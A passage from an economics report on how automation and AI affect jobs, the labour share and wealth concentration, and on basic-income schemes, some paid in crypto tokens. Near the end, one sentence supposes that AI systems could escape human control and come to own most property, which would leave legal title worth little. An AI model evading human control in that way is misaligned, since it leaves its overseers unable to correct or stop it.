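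Brazil's order is the most relevant to basic income. In January 2025 its data protection authority banned World from paying people for iris scans, saying the money could interfere with free consent. A payment large enough to live on would put much more pressure on people than a few dozen tokens, because someone with no other income could hardly refuse the scan. States also require people to identify themselves to receive benefits, but those people can take the state to court and vote out the government that set the rules.

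*AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) criticised World for keeping iris data on centralised servers and for not publishing all of its technology. The foundation now uses multi-party computation, which splits the data between several computers so that none of them holds a readable code. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, told Fortune that everything is open source. This addresses part of the privacy objection, but it doesn't help people who agree to a scan only because they need the money.

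### Currencies that pay their own members

Some smaller projects build the basic income into the currency. Duniter, the software behind a currency called Ğ1, credits each member with one "universal dividend" a day. In Circles, which launched in 2020, every member issues one unit of a personal currency an hour, and others accept it if they trust that person. Balances in the current version shrink by about 7 per cent a year. *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020) proposes a similar design called Popcoin, in which all new money is split equally among participants and older coins steadily lose value, so that people who join late are not disadvantaged.

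This does redistribute wealth. Suppose one of ten members has 910 coins and the others have 10 each. If the system takes 10 per cent of every balance and shares out the resulting 100 coins equally, the rich member ends up with 829 and the others with 19 each. Bitcoin's rules have no such mechanism, which is partly why its early holders could keep so much of the supply.

But the shrinking works as a tax that people can avoid by holding something else. The member with 910 coins can spend them on a house or swap them for euros, if anyone will take them, and a wealthy outsider has no reason to join. The coins also buy only what members offer. A hairdresser with an empty chair loses little by accepting Circles, and a network of such people can trade work that would otherwise go unused. But she still has to pay her rent and electricity bill in euros. If machines produced most goods, members could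 buy those goods with Circles only if the machines' owners accepted them.

GoodDollar started in 2020 with backing from the trading company eToro. At first, supporters deposited cryptocurrency with online lending services and gave up the interest, which backed tokens that users could claim every day. Borrowers paid that interest, so the scheme did not depend only on later buyers of the token, but it needed a great deal of capital. At 5 per cent interest, deposits of $1 million earn $50,000 a year, or 50 cents each for 100,000 users. To pay each of them $1,000 a month, supporters would have to deposit $24 billion.

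### The Marshall Islands: a dollar payment with a token option

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people at its 2021 census, began paying a national basic income called Enra in November 2025. Every resident citizen receives about $200 a quarter, or $800 a year, according to FinanceFeeds' *Marshall Islands Basic Income Initiative Attracts Crypto-Linked Backers*. Pedrus's *UNIVERSAL BASIC INCOME IN RMI* gives a later quarterly figure of about $212. Children are included and there is no means test or work requirement, so Santens, in *The Marshall Islands Just Quietly Implemented the First National Universal Basic Income*, considers it a genuine UBI although the payments are small. The $800 is about 11 per cent of output per person. A family of five gets $4,000 a year, enough to help with bills but not to replace a wage.

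People can choose a cheque, a bank deposit or a token called USDM1, which arrives in a government-backed digital wallet. The Stellar Development Foundation's *World’s First OnChain Disbursement of Universal Basic Income* describes the token as a fully collateralised, digitally issued government bond. The foundation funded the token's development with a multimillion-dollar grant and promotes the Stellar blockchain, on which the token runs. Short-term US Treasury securities back each token, and holders can redeem it for dollars at face value, according to ChainCatcher's *The Marshall Islands distributes basic income to its citizens through Stellar*. So the token is close to a dollar stablecoin and has little in common with WLD.

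The money comes from the Compact Trust Fund, which holds more than $1.3 billion under an agreement with the United States that partly compensates the islands for decades of American nuclear tests. If everyone counted in the census were eligible, paying each person $800 a year would cost about $34 million annually, or 2.6 per cent of the fund. The government makes the payments from investment returns, capped at 4 per cent.

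The token may well be useful because the population is spread over remote atolls with few bank branches, and a transfer to a phone can arrive sooner than a cheque sent by boat. But recipients get the same number of dollars whether they choose the token or a cheque. Even if every citizen switched to USDM1, which might save the government printing and postage costs, the fund would still have to earn the $34 million.

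The country had once hoped to raise money by issuing its own cryptocurrency. In 2018 it passed a law to create the Sovereign as legal tender and to sell some of the coins to investors. The International Monetary Fund advised against the plan, and the coin never went into circulation.

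## What have automation and AI done to jobs and pay so far?

A universal payment, in dollars or tokens, would have to replace wages only if automation eliminated a large part of what people earn. Industrial robots and office software have taken over tasks for decades. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Earlier automation reduced employment and pay for some groups of workers, and AI may now be doing the same to young people in office jobs, but total employment has kept growing.

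### History: industrial robots and local jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known estimate of how robots affected jobs and pay in the United States in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). Because robot statistics cover industries rather than towns, they used each area's mix of industries to predict how many robots it gained between 1990 and 2007. An area that made cars would have gained many, and one that depended on tourism almost none. They based the predictions on how quickly the same industries in five European countries had adopted robots, so that a slump specific to American industry would not distort the result.

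Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets. For each extra robot per thousand workers, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77 per cent, relative to less exposed areas. They estimated smaller national falls, of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people in work and 0.42 per cent in wages, because robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere.

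The United States gained about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. With roughly 200 million people of working age, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share who have jobs is about 400,000 jobs. American employment grew by about 26 million over the same years, so robots slowed the growth a little.

Comparing regions shows only whether one did worse than another, so the national figure depends on a model of trade between them. Car makers owned nearly 40 per cent of the robots, and car towns had other troubles. But Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they treated the car industry separately and allowed for competition from Chinese imports.

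Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany with a similar method and found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but that new jobs in services made up for the loss. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries in *Robots at Work* (2018) and found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. The American result may therefore be partly due to how hard it is for laid-off factory workers there to find other work.

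### History: automation and American wages since 1980

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how automation affected pay. They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as sex, age and education, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016. The estimate was high for groups in which many people had done routine work in industries where automation had reduced the share of income paid to workers.

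The groups with high scores fell behind in pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in pay growth between groups of American workers. They also estimate that it lowered real wages by 8.8 per cent for men without a high school diploma and by 2.3 per cent for women without one.

This method estimates automation partly from falling labour shares, which offshoring and monopoly profits can also cause. Direct data on robots, machinery and specialised software gave similar results. Weaker unions and a minimum wage that lagged behind prices also held down low pay in these decades, so the top of the 50 to 70 per cent range may be too high.

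### Why firms that buy robots often hire more people

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the regional evidence. Michael Koch and colleagues, in *Robots and Firms* (2021), followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that firms adopting robots increased employment by about 10 per cent on average. Their output grew even faster, so labour costs fell as a share of output.

A firm that automates can add jobs by taking business from competitors, which then cut theirs. Suppose two makers of car parts employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and wins enough orders to grow to 110 workers, while its rival shrinks to 80. A study of the first firm alone would show a gain of 10 jobs, even though the two firms together lost 10.

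Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in France in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Of 55,390 manufacturing firms, 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, and hours worked at those firms rose by 10.9 per cent relative to other firms. But in industries where robot adoption was 20 percentage points higher, total industry employment fell by 3.2 per cent.

The same caution applies to early studies of AI. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased their sales and workforce, and that employment grew even in occupations that AI could supposedly replace. These firms were larger and more productive than average, and the study covers only years before ChatGPT.

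### New kinds of work

Machines take over tasks, but people also find new ones. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and colleagues, estimates that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. The paper identifies new work by comparing the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles from decade to decade. "Wind turbine technician" and "sommelier", for example, were both added in 2010.

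The new jobs haven't always suited the people who lost the old ones. Until 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, according to Autor and colleagues, it has been mostly professional work for graduates and, to a lesser extent, low-paid service work.

The creation of new tasks for workers has also slowed relative to automation. In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used changes in industries' labour shares to estimate how both affected demand for labour. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 per cent. Past job creation therefore gives little assurance that new tasks will keep up with AI.

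### Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on generative AI comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

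Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. The widely quoted figure of 19 per cent measures the gap between the two, not the fall itself. For every 100 young people in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the least exposed ones.

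The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no similar pattern, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

Firms have reduced the number of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI mostly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing those they had. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay in the two groups has hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

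AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its Claude models to hand over a task or to get help with it. Young workers' employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over, but where they mostly got help, employment held steady or grew, especially for experienced workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than it replaces experience.

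Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, and they tested several other explanations:

- Education. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left young graduates less well prepared. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. In another version of the sample the remaining 6 points could be chance. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI replaces exactly what colleges teach.
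- The end of the pandemic boom. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, which leaves 17 that it can't explain.
- Interest rates. They began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates makes almost no difference.
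- Remote work. Firms may be less willing to train beginners who work from home. Adjusting for it reduces the 18 points only to 15. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), however, Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much more of the pattern.

More seriously, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. The fall was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, and the true figure could be zero. The results are close for professional services, information and finance, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. Large firms are over-represented in ADP's data, so some young people may have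 found similar jobs at small firms that the sample misses.

Government records partly support this. A 2026 Census Bureau study by Tucker found less hiring of young people in industries exposed to AI, and an analysis of California unemployment claims found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom. The office-job gap is probably real, but its size across the American economy is uncertain.

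### Permanent hiring in France

The pattern is similar in France, where employment law is different. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared occupations that generative AI can easily perform or assist with to those it can't. Since the end of 2022, hiring of young people into permanent jobs has fallen more in the first group.

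Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Hiring of junior staff in office jobs fell by 28 per cent, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

These falls in hiring don't mean that 75,000 more young people are out of work each year, because fewer contracts also ended, and some of the people not hired would have replaced workers who instead stayed. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

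Remote work is again hard to rule out as a cause, since the French jobs that people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. A weak economy could also explain part of the pattern, because firms unsure about next year's orders put off permanent hiring first.

### Why Canada looks different

Canadian data cast more doubt on AI as the cause. In a study published in late October 2026, Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare hiring in jobs with low exposure to AI and in jobs where AI might replace people. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the hiring rates for the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026:

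| Group | Before November 2022 | Before August 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 29, low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| Ages 15 to 29, jobs AI might replace | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% | −24% |

Youth hiring fell about three times as much, in relative terms, in the jobs that AI affects least as in those it affects most. AI alone would cause the opposite pattern. Hiring for coding jobs did drop sharply, but it had risen above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people then. He also points to American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration.

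The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one and includes teenagers who stack shelves. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, shows that vacancies for such entry-level jobs have recently fallen faster than other vacancies. A decline in shop and restaurant jobs could therefore hide a smaller AI effect among graduates.

The Bank of Canada's findings are closer to the American result. It found that unemployed people now have more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rates at which workers lose or leave their jobs have stayed similar. But it also found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations has been higher since 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

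### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone there uses it. To find out about actual use, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

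One study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged their use with those that did not. By 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in any of the occupations studied, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time, which helps explain why so little changed.

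The study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on existing Danish employees during the chatbots' first two years. It is weaker evidence about the more capable systems that arrived after 2024, and about graduates whom firms never hired, since they don't appear among a workplace's employees.

### Has total employment fallen?

There is no sign of overall job loss from AI so far. In a sample of American payrolls, employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures slightly overstate job growth because the sample includes only firms that survived.

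The young are too few to change the total much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If AI had caused the entire gap, and none of the missing workers had found another job, the loss would be:

10% × 57% × 21% = 1.2% of all jobs in the sample

Many found other jobs, since employment for the whole age group fell by only 1.9 per cent. The slower growth of exposed jobs is still a loss for people who trained for them and now work in a lower-paid field.

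In Canada, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not, according to *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) reports that employment was 21.1 million and that the unemployment rate fell 0.3 percentage points in a month to 6.4 per cent.

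Employers don't appear to be planning imminent mass layoffs either. The Banque de France (2026) analysed a survey of euro-area firms and found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. But growing firms may be more inclined to buy new technology, and executives' hiring forecasts can be wrong.

AI could still replace workers on a large scale later. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use it only modestly.

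### The labour share and what moves it

Workers can receive a smaller share of what the economy produces even when employment doesn't fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the American labour share fell from roughly 63 per cent in 2000 to 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, among the lowest levels since the series began in 1947. More than half of the fall had happened by 2016, so generative AI can't have caused most of it.

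International comparisons are harder. The simplest measure divides employees' pay by total output, which gives about 50 per cent for the United States. In Eurostat's national accounts for 2024, the figure was roughly 53 per cent for Germany, 51 for France, 40 for Italy and under 30 for Ireland. The gap between Italy and Germany overstates how much worse off Italian workers are, because around a fifth of them are self-employed and none of their income counts as employees' pay. Foreign companies book large profits in Ireland, which inflates its output and lowers its percentage.

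The International Labour Organization includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work in its measure of labour income. By this measure, labour's share of world income fell from 53.9 per cent in 2004 to 52.3 per cent in 2024, a much smaller decline than in the United States.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the labour income of self-employed people by assuming that they earn the same hourly wage as employees. If a consultant makes $100 an hour and the average employee makes $35, the Bureau counts $35 as labour income and $65 as capital income, even if her only equipment is a laptop. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that this method accounted for about a third of the decline in the official American labour share up to then.

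Accounting for software creates a different problem in measuring the labour share. American statisticians used to treat a company's research and much of its software as running costs, but now count them as investment. The change raises measured output and assigns the extra income to capital, although much of that income only covers depreciation. Dongya Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that this treatment explains the entire long-run decline in the American labour share.

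Housing distorts labour share figures for whole economies. National accounts treat homeowners as if they rented their homes from themselves and count that rent as capital income, so if rents double, the labour share falls even though no machine has replaced anyone. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for the whole long-run increase in the capital share, after depreciation, across the seven largest rich economies. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton later removed housing, treated the self-employed consistently across countries, and found that the labour share had still fallen in the United States but was roughly stable in the main European economies.

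Housing can't explain the decline in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes. Some of that decline is probably real, and economists attribute it to automation, offshoring and the growth of very large, profitable companies.

If AI reduces workers' share of income, the fall will probably appear first in individual industries. France's statistics institute, Insee (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry adds has been rising. Unless programmers' pay has risen enough to make up for both changes, a growing share of that value is going to the owners of software companies.

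## When does automation shift income from workers to owners?

Programming is one industry where automation may already be moving income from workers to owners. That doesn't necessarily mean the same will happen across the whole economy, because programmers can take other jobs, and cheaper software can make those jobs more productive. Economists have worked out when automation raises workers' pay, when it raises their pay but reduces their share of income, and when it reduces both.

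### How machines take over tasks

Most economists who study automation treat production as a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines, whichever are cheaper. Suppose there are ten tasks and buyers spend the same amount on each. Machines do four and workers do six, so workers receive 60 per cent of income. If machines take over one more task, the workers who did it move to the five that remain, and workers' share of income falls to 50 per cent.

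The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker was $100 and the labour share was 60%, each worker earned $60. The new machine cuts the share to 50% but raises output, because it does its task more cheaply than people did and because the remaining tasks now have more workers. If output rises to $120, workers still earn $60, and if it rises to $150, they earn $75. But a machine that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces might raise output only to $102, and the average wage would then fall to $51. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who studied the effect of robots on American jobs, call this "so-so" automation.

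A fall in labour's share of income may raise average pay in rich countries. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) fitted a production function to data from the United States and eleven other countries, and estimated that a lower labour share would do so in all twelve. They attributed about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

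Autor and Kausik's estimate is fragile because it depends on the unit in which they measure capital. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, in dollars or euros, and measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars could reverse the result. They also assume that companies compete. If companies instead use market power to take a larger share of income, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, because workers would get a smaller share without any increase in output to make up for it.

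### What happens if capital grows tenfold

The elasticity of substitution determines how the income from additional capital is split. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20 per cent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 2, and about 5 per cent more when it is 0.5. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, shows what follows:

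Y = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − (1 ÷ elasticity)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, which stays at 1. When capital is also 1, output is 1 and owners receive 40 per cent of it. Capital then grows to 10.

With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so K^ρ is the square root of 10, or 3.16. The capital term is 0.4 × 3.16 = 1.26 and the labour term is 0.6. Squaring their sum, 1.86, gives an output of 3.48. The capital share is 1.26 ÷ 1.86, or 68 per cent. Workers get the other 32 per cent of output, or 1.12.

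The table compares three elasticities. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6.)

| | Capital = 1 | Capital = 10, elasticity 0.5 | Capital = 10, elasticity 1 | Capital = 10, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.51 | 3.48 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| Total wages | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |
| Owners' income | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Income per unit of capital | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

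Suppose owners have ten times as many machines as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, there aren't enough people to operate them, so owners' income falls to a quarter of its old level and workers' pay more than doubles. With an elasticity of 2, owners' income grows almost sixfold and wages rise by 86 per cent. Workers earn less than they would with an elasticity of 0.5, even though the economy produces more than twice as much as it would in that case.

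### When wages fall too

In this example more capital always raises wages, because there is only one kind of capital and workers can use all of it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI, which does the same tasks as workers, from the ordinary equipment that both need. In this model, more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity between AI and workers is above 1. If the amount of ordinary equipment stays the same, more AI lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. AI is then such a close substitute for workers that adding more of it has much the same effect as adding workers, because it leaves less equipment for each one.

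Even perfect robot workers would not necessarily reduce wages. The economist Philip Trammell compares their arrival to population growth, since the number of workers can double without lowering wages if investors build enough equipment for everyone. Wages fall if land or other natural resources run short, because each worker or robot then has less to work with.

Wages can also fall when investors move their money from tools for human workers to robots that work alone. If the robots become more productive, investors stop replacing tools until the remaining ones yield the same return as the robots. In a simple version of Trammell's model, where workers and the owners of their tools split the income equally, doubling the robots' productivity eliminates three-quarters of the tools and halves wages. Total output rises, but owners receive all of the increase.

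### Why Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Wars and other shocks interrupt this process. In the December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast often covers AI, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

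Saving by the rich raises the capital share only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think it has been lower:

- A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.
- Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares.
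- If capital could already grow without more labour, better technology should have kept speeding up growth. The leading economies have instead grown fairly steadily for centuries.

Piketty's main evidence for a higher elasticity came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce and its share of income was low. With an elasticity below 1, scarcity should have raised that share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily then, and that the pattern may reverse if housing is excluded. Their case about the past is strong and is consistent with Autor and Kausik's elasticity estimates of about 0.9 for the United States and 0.7 for the other countries.

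Full automation would change this. Trammell and Patel define it as a world where machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute. Robots could then build and operate more robots, so additional capital would stay useful without additional workers. In that world, Trammell and Patel expect the capital share of income to approach 100 per cent.

Income would then be distributed like wealth. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer households hold most of their wealth in their homes, which don't help build robots, while richer households own most of the shares. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest the coefficient could settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country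 is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

If nobody earned wages, the ratio of one family's wealth to another's would stay constant if both saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, but it would grow if the richer family saved a larger share and earned a higher return. Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $1 million. The richer family earns 8 per cent a year and reinvests three-quarters of it, so its wealth grows by 6 per cent a year. The other earns 6 per cent and reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 3 per cent. After 50 years the richer family has 42 times as much as the other, up from 10 times. If the other family could also save $20,000 a year from wages, the ratio would be 28.

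Rich investors can earn higher returns because good advice has fixed costs and because the fastest-growing companies are often private, so small investors can't buy their shares. Better AI advice might narrow the gap. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) found that lasting differences in returns affected the distribution of wealth more than wealth-tax avoidance did. But it based the size of those differences on past data, and nobody knows how large they would be after full automation.

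Automation could also concentrate wealth in certain countries. Poor countries have caught up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer be an advantage if AI replaced workers. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that pays foreign companies for its AI, foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the country's capital, even though the payments stay at roughly an eighth of output.

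### Would the capital share keep rising?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 per cent. He argues that this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that keeps growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires every additional machine to earn enough to cover its loss of value and still reward savers for waiting, however many machines already exist.

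In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, the return on additional capital falls from 40 per cent towards 16 per cent, but never below it. The result depends on what savers need:

| Annual loss of value | Return savers want | Total needed | Where investment stops | Capital share there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 8% | Never | Approaches 100% |
| 17% | 3% | 20% | Capital = 36 | 80% |
| 30% | 3% | 33% | Capital = 2 | 48% |

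A 30 per cent annual loss of value is realistic for AI chips because better ones quickly replace them. Albrecht concludes that the progress that lets machines replace people also makes it harder for capital to grow without limit.

This objection is weaker if new chips do the same work at a lower price, because investors then lose money on old chips but pay less to replace them. Buildings and power plants also last much longer than chips. Even if Albrecht is right that the share would stop rising, it could stop at 80 per cent, double the level in the example's starting year. The distribution of ownership would then matter far more than it does now.

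### Would people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*. He expects people to keep paying for work because a human did it, as they do with art and podcasts. He also points out that 81 per cent of American workers farmed in 1810, that about 1 per cent do now, and that the work that replaced farming paid better.

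The farming comparison is less helpful for full automation. Displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices because machines couldn't do those jobs. If machines can do every job equally well, workers have to rely on customers who prefer a human.

Trammell examined how far that preference could go in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He starts with a case that favours workers. A person can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, but only 1 from human performances:

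Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In a model where people buy machine-made goods and human performances, with the quantity of performances fixed at 1, workers receive 9 per cent of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods is 1, 52 per cent when it is 5, and 99 per cent when it is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so its price collapses. Even a mild preference for human work could therefore keep the labour share high.

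Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen, for three main reasons:

- **Other things stay scarce.** People will also compete for beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Some spending has no natural limit, because what counts is having more than a rival, as with armies and lawsuits.
- **Human services take time.** An evening at a concert is an evening without some other entertainment. If machines provide much better entertainment, many people might not attend the concert even if it were free.
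- **Inventors keep creating new goods.** An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and cheese, and would spend the rest of their income on songs. They bought cars and phones instead.

The third reason has the best historical support. Trammell cites research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. That should have raised labour's share of income as the country grew richer, but the share fell because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. But this evidence comes from a period when people made most new goods with the help of machines, so it can't show how customers will behave when the only difference between two services is that a human provides one of them.

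Even a stable labour share might not help most workers. Trammell notes that it could settle below 5 per cent of income, or go mostly to a few star entertainers.

### Would today's owners keep their property?

Thompson also finds it odd that AI could become so powerful and still leave humans in control under the property laws of 2025. He expects ideas about property to change if everyone has abundant goods. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but lists several that they leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that governments keep enforcing property rights however large fortunes become.

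If AI systems could own property, they might come to own most of it, since they would be the best investors. If they escaped human control, legal title to shares would be worth little. Full automation would therefore not necessarily concentrate wealth among human owners. These objections apply much less to the coming years, when companies and courts are likely to work much as they do now.

Thompson asks whether inequality would matter if everyone had all they needed. Mowshowitz would accept enormous differences in wealth in return for a long and comfortable life, but he worries that the rich could use their money to gain political power. A universal payment could end poverty and still leave the rich with that power.

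### How automation raises the return on wealth

Wealth can also concentrate long before machines do everything. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model in which automation makes fortunes grow faster:

1. Machines take over tasks, so firms need more capital.
2. Savers provide it only if they earn a higher return.
3. Families who already have wealth and keep reinvesting it pull further ahead.
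4. Some families lose their fortunes, for example through bad investments or heirs who spend everything. They start again with only their wages, which limits how far wealth concentrates.

The second step is where Moll and colleagues differ from Albrecht. His basic model assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, say 3 to 5 per cent. New investment then continues until the return falls back to that level, and in the long run workers receive the gains from automation. In Moll and colleagues' model, the return stays higher and owners keep part of the gains. They use this equation:

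Productivity gain = (labour share × change in wages) + (capital share × change in the cost of using capital)

Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 per cent, the capital share is 34.5 per cent, and the cost of using capital rises by 10 per cent. Owners' higher returns take 3.45 percentage points, more than the whole gain, so wages fall by about 1.5 per cent. If productivity rose by 10 per cent instead, wages would rise by 10 per cent. Workers are most at risk from machines that replace many people but add little output.

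Moll and colleagues simulated enough automation to match the rise in the share of American income going to owners of capital, from 34.5 per cent in 1980 to 43 per cent in 2014. In the simulation, output rose by 11 per cent and the return on wealth rose from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, but the average wage was 3 per cent lower in 2020 and 1 per cent lower in the long run. In a version of the model that included risky investments, automation accounted for about three-quarters of the rise in inequality among the highest American incomes.

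Most of this effect came from changes in who owned the capital. If ownership had stayed as it was in 1980, each percentage point added to the capital share would have raised the top 1 per cent's share of income by only 0.07 points. Their share doubled from 10 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2012.

The evidence on returns fits the model. Interest rates on safe assets have fallen since 1980, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the overall return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. This doesn't prove that automation caused the rise, because higher profit margins and lower taxes on capital have the same effect on wealth in the model.

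### When workers can't insure their wages

People can hardly insure themselves against AI making their skills less valuable, which economists call a case of incomplete markets. Households save instead, and those with few savings have to spend less when their wages fall. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, modelled such an economy under two sets of assumptions and compared each version with the same economy without automation.

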